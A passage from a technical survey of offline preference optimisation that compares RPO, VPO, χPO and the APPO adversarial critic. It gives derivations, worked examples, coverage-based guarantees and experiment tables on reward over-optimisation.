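A(π, r) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · L(r).

A(π, r) is the policy's advantage over a *baseline policy*, π_base, which may differ from the reference policy. (Liu and colleagues weight the advantage by η instead of weighting the data-fit loss by λ, so their η is 1/λ.) The critic's problem is the same as in SPAC because the KL penalty doesn't depend on r, but the policy's payoff now includes the data-fit loss.

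The earlier example shows what this changes. The reference policy writes a and b half the time each, 75% of raters prefer a, and λ is 1. Leave out the KL penalty and let the critic give its best reply to each policy:

| Probability of a | Critic's gap | Advantage under the critic | Data-fit loss | Shared payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.10 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| 62% | 0.52 | 0.064 | 0.596 | 0.660 |
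| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 100% | −1.10 | −0.549 | 1.112 | 0.562 |

As before, the policy stops at 62% with separate payoffs, where only the third column counts, and at 75% with a shared payoff. Going from 62% to 75% lowers the policy's advantage by 0.064 but raises the critic's data-fit loss by 0.097, and the shared payoff counts that increase in the policy's favor.

The shared payoff also makes the policy's problem easier. When the policy changes slightly, the critic adjusts its reply, but the critic is already at a minimum, so a small adjustment barely changes the payoff. The slope of the payoff is therefore just the critic's gap, and the policy can follow an ordinary gradient until the gap reaches zero, without the correction that separate payoffs required. (The match with the raters' 75% is a coincidence. At λ = 0.5 the policy stops at 62.5%, and from λ = 2 it always writes a.)

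### From the game to the loss

The derivation has four steps.

1. Swap the order of moves, so that the critic commits to a reward function first and the policy replies.

2. Solve for the policy. The best reply to r is π_r, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), just as in DPO. It earns β · E[log Z(x)], so only the critic's problem remains:

   minimise over r: β · E[log Z(x)] − E_base[r(x, y)] + λ · L(r).

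3. Replace the reward with r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x). The two log Z terms cancel, and L(r) becomes the DPO loss of π_r.

4. Drop the term that contains only π_ref, which training can't change, and divide by λ. This leaves

   minimise over π: L_DPO(π) + (β/λ) · E_base[−log π(y | x)].

The second term, which comes from the critic's pessimism, is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline policy's responses. The critic can lower the policy's score relative to the baseline by raising the rewards of the baseline's responses, and the best policy for those higher rewards produces such responses more often.

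Only step 1 needs special conditions. Liu and colleagues require the class of reward functions to be compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the payoff to be "convex-like". This means that for any two reward functions in the class and any weighted average of their payoffs, some function in the class has a payoff no higher than that average against every policy. A convex class, which contains every weighted average of its members, meets the second requirement, and linear rewards form such a class.

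These conditions guarantee only that the payoff is the same in either order. The KL penalty keeps the policy the same too. Without it, every mixture of *a* and *b* in the earlier example is an equally good reply to a critic that moves first. With β = 0.1 and the reference policy as baseline, the critic leaves a gap of about 0.10 between *a* and *b*, and the only best reply is to write *a* 73% of the time. DPO alone would almost always write *a* at this β.

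### What the imitation term changes

The baseline can be any policy whose responses the data cover. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset, which makes the term easy to add to existing DPO code but also makes the method less cautious. In the example, 75% of the preferred responses are a, and using them as the baseline makes the policy write a 93% of the time instead of 73%.

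In the three-response example, DPO's loss ignored how much probability went to c, a response outside the data. The term fixes this by rewarding imitation of a, and any probability on c leaves less for a.

Tuning DPO's β can't replace the imitation term. Liu and colleagues point out that β changes the size of each comparison's gradient but not its direction, which always raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one equally. The imitation term adds a push towards the preferred response alone, and this push lasts longer because DPO's fades as the preferred response pulls ahead. With the experiments' η of 0.005 (λ = 200), the formula makes the imitation push only 1% as strong as DPO's at the start. The two are equal once the preferred response scores about 5.3 higher than the rejected one.

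The guarantee requires only single-policy coverage. If λ grows as √n and β shrinks as 1/√n, the shortfall relative to any covered policy also shrinks as 1/√n. The bound is looser than FREEHAND's because it contains C² instead of C and, for rewards that span five points, a factor of about 22,000 instead of 150. In return, the theorem's λ doesn't depend on C, which nobody knows in practice.

The theorem is little help in choosing λ for a real model. For 60,000 comparisons, rewards that span one point, a million reward functions and δ = 5%, it gives an η of about 0.006, close to the value in the experiments. But if every setting of a 7-billion-parameter network counts as a separate function, it gives an η of about 400.

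### The Zephyr experiments

Liu and colleagues retrained two families of Zephyr chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One used the same fine-tuned Mistral starting model and UltraFeedback data as the SPAC experiment. The other started from a fine-tuned Gemma model and used a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. DPO and RPO had the same settings apart from the imitation term.

GPT-4 judged all the results below. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's on 805 questions, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

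| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against starting model | 77.3% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 17.27% | 21.01% | 13.69% | 13.85% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 21.15% | 23.28% | 15.36% | 15.51% |

RPO is ahead in every evaluation, though the Gemma models are nearly tied on AlpacaEval. In direct comparisons, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time with Mistral and 54% with Gemma. Each figure is based on 150 prompts and has a standard error of about four points, so neither result alone rules out a tie.

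The preferred responses also kept a much higher probability under RPO than under DPO. Liu and colleagues interpret this as reduced over-optimisation. But RPO's loss includes a term that directly trains the model to keep this probability high, so the result mainly confirms that the term works as designed.

The fall in probability under DPO is harmful only if the lost probability goes to worse responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) warns that it can go to responses outside the data. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO lowers the probability of every response except the one the model already rated most likely.

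### Caution offline, exploration online

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at nearly the same loss in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. Their method (VPO) fits the reward model with an extra term for its *value*, the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy could earn under that model. The term favours reward models with a low value when the data is fixed, but its sign flips to favour a high value when the policy can collect new labels.

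To fix the absolute level of reward, Cen and colleagues require the average reward to be zero under a fixed *calibration policy*, π_cal, which plays the part of RPO's baseline. The same substitution as before then gives, for a positive weight w,

offline: L_DPO(π) − w · E_cal[log π(y | x)]

online: L_DPO(π) + w · E_cal[log π(y | x)].

The offline loss pulls the policy towards the calibration policy, and the online loss pushes it away. Optimism makes sense online because new labels can correct it. If the policy tries a response whose estimated reward is too high, the labeller rejects it and the estimate falls. A fixed dataset gets no new labels, so such errors go uncorrected.

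If the preferred responses serve as π_cal, the offline loss is the same as RPO's. If π_cal is the reference policy, the extra term penalizes KL(π_ref ‖ π), which reverses the usual order. This penalty strongly discourages the policy from dropping responses that the reference policy produces, but it penalizes new ones only weakly. If the policy moves half its probability to responses that the reference policy never produces and scales down the rest evenly, the penalty is 0.69, whereas the usual KL divergence would be infinite.

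Cen and colleagues prove guarantees for linear rewards. The offline bound shrinks as 1/√n but also depends on how well the data cover the policy that training produces, so it is weaker than a single-policy guarantee. The online bound has a factor of exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward weights. This factor is about 160,000 at C = 1 and β = 0.1.

One test of the offline version of VPO used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and paired each correct answer with every wrong one. DPO's accuracy fell significantly after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady. This is a limited test of pessimism because the comparisons already include every available answer.

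One online test compared VPO with DPO by training a Zephyr model for three rounds with labels from another AI model. VPO's best length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 22.53%, compared with 22.19% for DPO, but DPO was slightly ahead in the third round. On MT-Bench, VPO finished at 7.61 and DPO at 7.46. These gains are too small to show that optimism helped.

### Imitation terms in published training recipes

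Developers were adding imitation terms to DPO before this theory appeared. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a DPO stage with β = 0.1 and an imitation loss on the preferred responses with a weight of 0.2. Meta's stated reasons for adding this loss were to keep the format of the responses intact and to stop the probability of preferred responses from falling.

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that evaluates other models' answers. Its developers tried weights of 0.5 and 1 for the imitation loss and used 1. They applied this loss only to the preferred responses, to avoid making poor ones more likely. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO with β = 0.5 and appears to use no imitation loss.

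These weights are a poor guide to how pessimistic a recipe is, because the imitation loss can be either a sum or an average over tokens. RPO's formula uses a sum and gives it a weight of β/λ. If Llama 3's loss is also a sum, its numbers imply λ = 0.5, which is very pessimistic. If the loss is an average over a 300-token response, they imply λ = 150, which is close to the 200 in the Zephyr experiments.

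*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tested the term separately on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The best of five weights between 0.01 and 0.5 was 0.03, which raised the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 24.3% to 26.1% but left the ordinary score at 21.9%. The researchers chose the weight on the same benchmark, so the gain may be slightly overstated. Their own method, which modifies DPO to ignore the reference policy on pairs where that policy favours the rejected response, had a length-controlled score of 28.8% and an ordinary score of 28.5%.

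### A counterexample without convexity

Huang and colleagues show that the swap in step 1 can fail if the class of reward functions isn't convex. The single-policy guarantee then no longer holds for the combined loss, even though the original game may still work.

Their problem has two prompts and a class of just two reward functions, the true one and a rival. The functions differ only on the second prompt. With 1,000 comparisons, that prompt looks like this:

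| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Rival reward | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare 1 | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rare 2 | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The data cover the decent response well, so a method with a single-policy guarantee should do about as well as always writing it. But in roughly 37% of datasets, no comparison for this prompt contains either rare response, so both reward functions fit the labels equally well. (Huang and colleagues prove that a stricter event has a probability of at least 6%.)

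A critic that moves first has to pick one of the two. Their payoffs tie because they are mirror images, so the critic may pick the rival. At β = 0.05, the policy's best reply is then to write Rare 2 about 96% of the time. Training has therefore lowered the true reward on this prompt from 0.25, under the reference policy, to 0.02. The decent response earns 0.5.

The proof breaks the tie in the least favourable way, but the failure doesn't depend on an exact tie. If the rival gave Rare 2 a reward of 0.99 instead of 1, its payoff would be slightly lower, so the critic would always choose it.

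In the original order, the policy moves first and the critic can answer with either function. Heavy use of Rare 2 would earn almost nothing under the true reward, so the policy gives the decent response 99.8% of the time. Adding the average of the two functions to the class would have the same effect on the swapped game. Neither rare response beats the decent one under the average, so the best policy earns less than it would under either original function. A critic that moves first therefore picks the average, which a convex class always contains.

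A larger β doesn't help. The first prompt has one response that is only slightly better than the others, and if β is above 1/(2 log n), about 0.07 here, the policy stays too close to the reference policy to favour that response enough. The loss is then at least about 0.04/log n. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. Changing λ doesn't help either, because the labels don't contain the information needed to distinguish the two functions. On the same problem, the loss of Huang and colleagues' own method, χ² preference optimisation, shrinks as 1/√n.

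### What this means for language models

In DPO's terms, averaging two reward functions means taking the geometric mean of the two policies' probabilities for each whole response and rescaling the result. A convex class would have to contain this mixture for every pair of policies in it. A network that writes one token at a time can't generally represent the mixture exactly, so the proof of RPO's guarantee doesn't carry over to language models.

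Huang and colleagues conclude that the combined loss is "insufficient to mitigate overoptimization", but the counterexample shows only that the loss can fail on some problems. Its class has only two members, and neither can represent uncertainty about the rare responses. A large network could probably avoid this failure by giving both responses a middling reward. But it would have to do something similar for all prompts at once, and training would have to find that solution.

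The result doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, who state the condition explicitly. Their paper also suggests a partial reply, since the class of all Lipschitz-continuous reward functions (those that change at a limited rate) meets the condition. A large network might come close to such a class, but the theorem doesn't cover approximations.

The optimistic online loss avoids the problem, and Huang and colleagues cite a proof that it works for general policy classes without requiring convexity. Flipping the sign turns the policy's maximisation into a second minimisation, and two minimisations can be done in either order. With fixed data, the critic minimises the same payoff that the policy maximises, so the order can change the answer.

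## Would a stronger penalty for leaving the data do instead?

A developer can also drop the critic, keep the ordinary fitted reward, and penalise the policy more for moving away from the reference policy. PPO and DPO already penalise this movement using the KL divergence, but that penalty grows too slowly to stop over-optimisation. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence grows much faster, and Huang and colleagues prove that a method based on it needs only single-policy coverage. Some papers from 2025 and 2026 get good error rates from the KL penalty without any pessimism, but they measure success differently, and the results for games also need much broader coverage.

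### Why the KL penalty is weak

Suppose a policy raises one response's probability from 0.001 to 0.1. The response then adds 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46, to the KL divergence. At β = 0.1 the penalty for this is 0.046 points of reward, so the change raises the policy's objective if the reward model over-estimates the response by half a point. If the response had started at one in a million, the penalty would be only 2.5 times as large, although the data would probably contain no example of it.

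If a response has a reference probability of 0.001 and an estimated reward of 1, and every other response has an estimated reward of 0, the best policy under the KL penalty at β = 0.1 produces that response 96% of the time.

The χ² divergence depends on the average probability ratio, which served as a measure of coverage in the first section. Here C(π) stands for that average:

C(π) = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], with y written by π

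χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = (C(π) − 1) / 2.

The response whose probability rose from 0.001 to 0.1 adds 0.1 × 100, or 10, to C(π). If its probability had started at one in a million, it would add 10,000.

This ratio also measures how uncertain a policy's estimated reward is. Suppose the data contain n responses to one prompt, each with a numerical score whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. A response appears about n · π_ref(y) times, so its average score has a variance of about 1/(n · π_ref(y)). The policy's expected reward weights these averages by π(y), which gives a variance of

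Σ_y π(y)² / (n · π_ref(y)) = C(π)/n.

With 1,000 scores, the standard error is about 0.03 for the reference policy and 0.10 for the policy that writes the rare response 10% of the time.

A similar bound holds for reward models fitted to comparisons. Let ε be the model's root-mean-square error on reward gaps between two responses from the reference policy. If one of the two responses comes from π instead, the average error is at most ε · √C(π). The KL divergence gives no comparable bound, because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio.

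### χ² preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues' method, χ² preference optimisation (χPO), starts from the usual objective with an extra penalty:

maximise over π: E[r̂(x, y)] − β · χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The χ² term restrains the policy, and the KL term is needed to keep DPO's substitution valid. With χ² alone, the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the ratio then no longer determines the reward. Any positive weight on the KL term prevents this, and the guarantee stays the same if this weight is smaller than β.

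At the best policy, the reward satisfies

r̂(x, y) = β · φ(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x, where φ(z) = z + log z.

As in DPO, the last term cancels when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt. This leaves

L_χPO(π) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ( clip[ β · φ(π(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ)) − β · φ(π(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ)) ] ).

χPO replaces the log z in DPO with z + log z, where z is the probability the trained policy gives a response divided by the probability the reference policy gives it. This changes one line of code. χPO also clips the gap between the implied rewards of the two responses being compared to between −2R and 2R, where true rewards lie between 0 and R.

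The extra z matters most when the ratio is large. If the policy makes a response ten times as likely as the reference policy does, the response's implied reward is 2.3β in DPO and 12.3β in χPO. The same reward therefore raises a probability much less in χPO. With rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under the mixed penalty multiplies any probability by at most 1 + R/β, whereas the limit under KL alone is e^(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

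In the example above, the mixed penalty keeps the over-estimated response at 0.9% instead of 96%, but it barely limits a well-covered response. If the reference policy writes a response half the time and its reward is one point higher than the rest, the trained policy still writes it more than 99.9% of the time, because the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to that under the reference only has to rise from 1 to 2.

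### The guarantee and the idea of its proof

The theorem assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reference policy wrote the responses, and that the policy class contains the best policy under the mixed penalty. It also assumes that no policy in the class implies a reward gap larger than some V. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with any policy π° is at most a constant times

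ε · √C(π°) + β · C(π°) + ε²/β, where ε = V · e^(2R) · √(log(N/δ)/n)

and N is the number of policies in the class. Setting β = ε/√C(π°) makes the three terms equal, so the loss shrinks as 1/√n and depends only on the coverage of π°. Nobody knows C(π°) in advance, but β = ε also works, with C(π°) in place of its square root.

The proof treats the trained policy π̂ as a reward model, with implied reward β · φ(π̂/π_ref). Training fits this reward to the labels, so its error on the data is small. Huang and colleagues show that π̂ is the best policy for its own implied reward under the mixed penalty. So π̂ can do worse than π° only if the implied reward is too low for π° or too high for π̂.

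The error for π° is at most ε · √C(π°). The error for π̂ is at most ε · √C(π̂), which is harder to limit because nobody knows how far π̂ will move from the data. But the penalty on π̂ is proportional to C(π̂), so the error exceeds the penalty by at most ε + ε²/(2β), whatever C(π̂) is. A KL penalty can't give such a bound, because it grows more slowly than the possible error.

In Huang and colleagues' counterexample from the previous section, a wrong reward function causes the KL-penalised policy to produce a worthless rare response almost all the time. With the same rewards and the same β, the χPO policy produces the decent response more than 99% of the time.

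χPO relies partly on the assumption about V to rule out policies that favor unseen responses. In the three-response example of Liu and colleagues, χPO's loss, like DPO's, doesn't contain the probability of the unseen response c. At β = 1 and R = 1, the clip limits the reward gap to 2. The "mostly a" and "mostly c" policies from the earlier table both reach this limit, so they have the same loss. The "mostly c" policy implies that c's reward is 15 points above b's, so a small V would exclude it. But the loss doesn't enforce a small V for unseen responses, because the clip applies only to pairs in the data.

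### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. Both methods started from a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and used the same learning rate and other settings that weren't specific to one algorithm. GPT-4o judged whether each model's summaries beat a baseline. The table gives the average win rate and standard error over three random seeds.

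| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform about equally in the top row, which is a standard setup for DPO. χPO does better with longer training or a smaller β. In a two-pass run, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, while χPO kept improving until it levelled off in the second pass.

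Using the same β for both methods favours χPO in the harsher settings, because its penalty contains all of DPO's KL penalty plus the χ² term. A fairer comparison would give each method its own best β. The best results in the table are 56.5% and 55.8%, a difference smaller than either standard error. So the experiment is good evidence that χPO tolerates poor settings, but not that it produces a better model when both methods are well tuned.

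χPO also isn't immune to long training, since its win rate fell by eight points between the second and fourth pass at β = 0.05. Huang and colleagues describe it as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the table covers only one. They call the evaluation preliminary.

### Compared with an adversarial critic

χPO costs about as much to run as DPO. It needs only the probabilities of recorded responses under two models, whereas SPAC also generates new responses in every round. It also needs fewer settings, β and the clip, while SPAC has λ, η and the number of rounds. But neither theory tells a developer how to choose the main setting, because the best β and the best λ both depend on unknown coverage.

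χPO's proof asks for a policy class that contains one particular policy, whereas SPAC's reward class has to contain the true reward in every round. χPO's guarantee also covers the single policy that training returns, not a mixture. This is closer to what developers actually do, although whether a real network satisfies the limit on implied rewards is uncertain.

The larger difference is in which responses count as uncertain. χPO treats a response as uncertain if the reference policy rarely generates it. A critic can exploit a response only if reward functions that fit the labels give it different scores. Changing one word of a good answer may make it a thousand times less likely under the reference policy without changing its quality. χPO would penalise the new version heavily, but a critic would penalise it little if every plausible reward function scores the two versions alike.

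In Zhu and colleagues' four-response problem, a strong χ² penalty keeps the policy on the two responses that make up almost all the comparisons. Both are at least a point worse than response 4, which a method using the linear confidence set eventually finds through the features that the responses share. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier methods have guarantees based on this kind of structure, and that their own techniques appear unable to provide such guarantees.

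The χ² penalty also depends only on the two policies, so it is the same whatever comparisons the dataset contains, whereas a critic uses the labels. However, the χ² penalty does not require a search for a bad reward function.

### Faster rates for a different target

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, study the KL penalty with a different measure of success. They compare policies by their *penalised* reward,

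J_β(π) = E[r*(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and ask how far a policy falls short of the best possible J_β. With this measure, the error can shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n, so halving it takes only twice as much data.

The rate improves because J_β is curved around its maximum. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, the true reward gap is 1.10 and β = 1. The target policy then produces the better response 75% of the time. If the estimated gap is too high by 0.2, the learned policy's penalised reward is 0.0035 below the maximum. Halving the error to 0.1 reduces this shortfall to about a quarter, or 0.0009.

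Zhao and colleagues use pessimism to get this rate under single-policy coverage. Their algorithm applies pointwise pessimism to the fitted reward, then takes the best KL-penalised policy for the lowered reward. The loss is at most 1/β times the mean squared reward error under some policy between the learned one and the target. Since all the errors are underestimates, this mean is largest under the target policy, so the data only have to cover the target. The earlier version of the argument, which did not use pessimism, needed all-policy coverage. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) also uses a pessimistic algorithm, and gets the same rate for the reversed penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

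Zhao and colleagues need neither pessimism nor a coverage condition when they measure error against a χ²-penalised target, because this penalty keeps both the target and the learned policy close to the data. In their simulations, poorer coverage raised the error for the KL target but made little difference for the χ² target once the sample was large.

A policy can be close to a penalised target and still earn much less reward than it could. In the two-response example, the target writes the worse response a quarter of the time, which costs 0.27 points of true reward. More data can't reduce this cost at a fixed β. In general, the shortfall in true reward compared with a policy π° is at most

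β · KL(π° ‖ π_ref) + (the shortfall in J_β).

Getting close to the best reward therefore requires a small β, and the fast rate disappears as β shrinks. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out where this happens when the prompts and responses are few enough to list. Let K be the number of prompts times the number of responses times the target's largest probability ratio. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error in J_β is

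K/(βn) if β is above √(K/n), and √(K/n) if β is below it.

They prove that no method can do better in either case. With K = 100 and 10,000 samples, the error is about 0.01 at β = 1 but about 0.1 at any β up to 0.1. Their algorithm is also pessimistic.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) drops pessimism and uses the fitted reward directly. According to Ji, Di and colleagues, its offline bound also shrinks as 1/n but contains a factor of e^(1/β). This factor is the most by which a KL-penalised policy can multiply a response's probability when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty provides a form of all-policy coverage by itself. The factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Pessimism therefore adds little to the guarantee when the penalty is strong, but can improve it greatly when the penalty is weak.

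### Games without pessimism

The boldest claim against pessimism comes from research on games between two policies. Each policy writes a response, and its payoff is the chance that its response beats the other's. The goal is to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, these games can describe judges whose preferences form cycles.

Single-policy coverage is not enough for such games, because the learner also needs information about which responses could beat its policy. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover a best policy well, yet every algorithm makes a substantial error on at least one of them, no matter how large the dataset is.

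Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, add a KL penalty for each player. Their algorithm fits the payoffs by least squares and solves the estimated game, without lowering any estimate. They measure the *duality gap*, which adds up how much each player could gain in penalised payoff by switching to its best reply. It is 0 only at the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain. Their bound is proportional to

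(1/β + 1/β³) · C_uni · log(N/δ) / n,

where N is the number of payoff functions and C_uni measures coverage. Earlier pessimistic methods for these games had bounds that shrink as 1/√n.

The proof uses the fact that one player's gain is the other's loss. When both learned policies differ from the equilibrium, part of the estimation error appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The remaining errors involve only pairs in which one player follows its equilibrium policy.

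Under *unilateral coverage*, the data must cover all such pairs, whatever the other player does, and C_uni measures how well they do so. In the three-response example, the data would have to show how c compares with the equilibrium policy's responses, unless the learner could infer this from the payoff class. The condition therefore rules out the situation that pessimism is meant to handle. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that unilateral coverage is necessary for offline zero-sum games in general, so their assumption is reasonable for games. But learning a single policy with Bradley-Terry rewards can require much less coverage, and the case for pessimism still holds there.

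Zhang and colleagues also target the penalised game. With the constants in their derivation, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the bound more than 800-fold. If a developer lowers β as data accumulate, to approach the game without penalties, the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4), even if C_uni stays fixed. They also give a self-play version, in which both players repeatedly adjust their policies to the same fitted payoffs. Its guarantee applies to the final policies, unlike SPAC's.

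*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) extends the result to m players whose interests may partly coincide. It requires data in which any one player may do anything while the others follow the reference policy. This condition is easier to check, because the reference policy is known and the equilibrium isn't. The error for a Nash equilibrium again shrinks as 1/n, but the bound contains a factor of e^(m/β), which is about 485 million for two players at β = 0.1.

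Finding a Nash equilibrium in such games is often intractable. Chen and Zhang's practical algorithm instead finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a shared signal and none can gain by committing to another strategy before seeing the signal. The algorithm's statistical error shrinks only as 1/√n, as in earlier pessimistic methods.

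## What happens when a separate reward or preference model is trained against the policy?

SPAC and RPO derive the reward from the policy's own probabilities. This removes the need for a separate reward network, but a response's score can then change only when its probability does. Three methods published in 2025 instead train the critic as a separate model. This keeps the class of reward functions the same in every round, as the theory assumes, and lets developers train the policy with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, including PPO. However, it also uses more memory and makes training less stable, which SPAC avoids.

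### Judging whole trajectories

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the game to robot control. Their judge compares two trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions, and a trajectory's reward r(τ) is the sum of the rewards at its steps. Their method, APPO, first fits an ordinary reward model r̂ to the labelled pairs and then plays this game:

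policy (leads): maximise over π: A(π, r_π)

critic (follows): r_π minimises over r: A(π, r) + λ · D(r, r̂).

A is the advantage over the policy that collected the data. D is the *trajectory-pair loss*, an average over pairs of recorded trajectories τ and τ′:

D(r, r̂) = E | [r(τ) − r(τ′)] − [r̂(τ) − r̂(τ′)] |.

APPO uses a penalty in place of FREEHAND's confidence set, which nobody can search when the reward model is a neural network. The critic can choose any reward function, but its loss includes λ times the average amount by which that choice changes the reward gap between two recorded trajectories. Ordinary gradient methods can minimise this loss. The penalty also needs no preference labels, so it can be computed on any recorded trajectories.

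The penalty works because the data cover the best policy's trajectories. Let C be the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the best policy and its probability under the data-collecting policy. To lower the best policy's advantage one point below r̂'s estimate, the critic must change the recorded gaps by at least 1/C on average. When λ is above C, the penalty for this change is more than one point, and the proof uses it to cancel the underestimate. The penalty does not apply to trajectories unlike any in the data, so the critic can lower their rewards as far as the bounds allow.

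D also behaves differently from the data-fit loss near r̂. In the earlier example where 75% of raters prefer a to b, the critic shrinks the gap from 1.10 to 0.62 under the data-fit loss at λ = 5. Under D, the gap stays at 1.10 for every λ above 1. The data-fit loss is flat at its minimum, so small distortions barely increase it, whereas D rises from zero at a constant rate. This is why APPO's λ can stay fixed as the data grow, while SPAC's has to grow with √n.

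But D does not depend on how many labels support r̂. With many recorded trajectories but only a few hundred labelled comparisons, the critic's penalty for changing a gap is the same whether that gap is estimated well or badly. APPO therefore guards mainly against leaving the data, and much less against errors in r̂ on the data themselves.

### Training without running the robot

A language model can write a new response whenever the critic needs one. A robot with only recorded data can't try out its new policy, so APPO has to estimate the policy's advantage from the recorded states. A standard identity makes this possible:

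A(π, r) = Σ_h E[ Q(s_h, π) − Q(s_h, a_h) ].

Here h counts the steps, Q is the value function of π under r, and the average is over recorded states s_h and actions a_h. Q(s_h, π) is the value of letting π choose the action at that state. The critic can therefore search over value functions instead of reward functions. The Bellman equation gives the reward as an action's value minus the expected value of the next state under π. As in DPO, one network has two roles, here value function and reward model.

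The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit r̂ to M labelled pairs, and fit a model of how actions change the state to N unlabelled pairs.
2. Find the value function f_t that minimises the critic's objective against the current policy π_t.
3. Update the policy: π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s) · exp(η · f_t(s, a)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds and return the mixture of all the policies.

Kang and Oh assume that their function classes contain the true reward, the true dynamics and every value function. The loss compared with the best policy is then at most a constant times the sum of three errors:

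- from the labels: C · κ · √(H · log(N_R/δ) / M), where H is the number of steps and N_R the number of reward functions
- from the unlabelled trajectories: R · H · √(H · T · log(H · N_F/δ) / N), where N_F is the number of value functions (if the class of dynamics models is extremely large, its size matters instead)
- from stopping after T rounds: R · H · √(log K / T), where K is the number of actions.

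More rounds reduce the last error but increase the one before it. Halving the total error therefore takes four times as many labels and rounds, but 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories. FREEHAND would need only four times as many unlabelled trajectories, but it can't be run in practice.

C can be very large because the ratios multiply along a trajectory. If the best policy is 1.5 times as likely as the data-collecting policy to take the right action at each of 25 steps, C is about 25,000. The theorem requires λ to be larger than that, but in their experiments Kang and Oh used a setting equivalent to a λ of about 33. They also replaced the dynamics model with the recorded next state.

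APPO was tested on eight tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems, with 500 or 1,000 comparisons between 25-step segments. The labels came from the simulator's true reward. The datasets were a good choice because offline algorithms can't succeed on them with random or constant rewards, as they sometimes can on other datasets. The main baseline fits the same reward model and then runs implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm. The table gives success rates for five tasks with 1,000 comparisons, averaged over five random seeds.

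| Task | IQL, fitted reward | Best other baseline | APPO | IQL, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 8.5% | 36.7% | 59.0% | 88.3% |
| Press it behind a wall | 0.5% | 14.1% | 63.0% | 56.3% |
| Turn a dial | 69.4% | 68.8% | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| Sweep | 87.5% | 38.3% | 17.4% | 98.3% |
| Pull a lever | 89.0% | 72.9% | 77.0% | 98.5% |

APPO had the highest success rate of the preference-based methods in eight of the 16 tests. Its success rate averaged 55% over all 16, compared with 50% for IQL with the fitted reward. Kang and Oh claim only that it is comparable to the best existing methods, which seems right given how much the results vary between tasks.

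On two tasks, APPO even beat IQL trained on the true reward. Better handling of reward uncertainty can't explain that, because the true reward has no uncertainty. Some of the differences in the table must therefore come from other parts of the two algorithms. The experiment shows that an adversarial critic can work in practice, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of pessimism about rewards.

### Making the reward model pessimistic first

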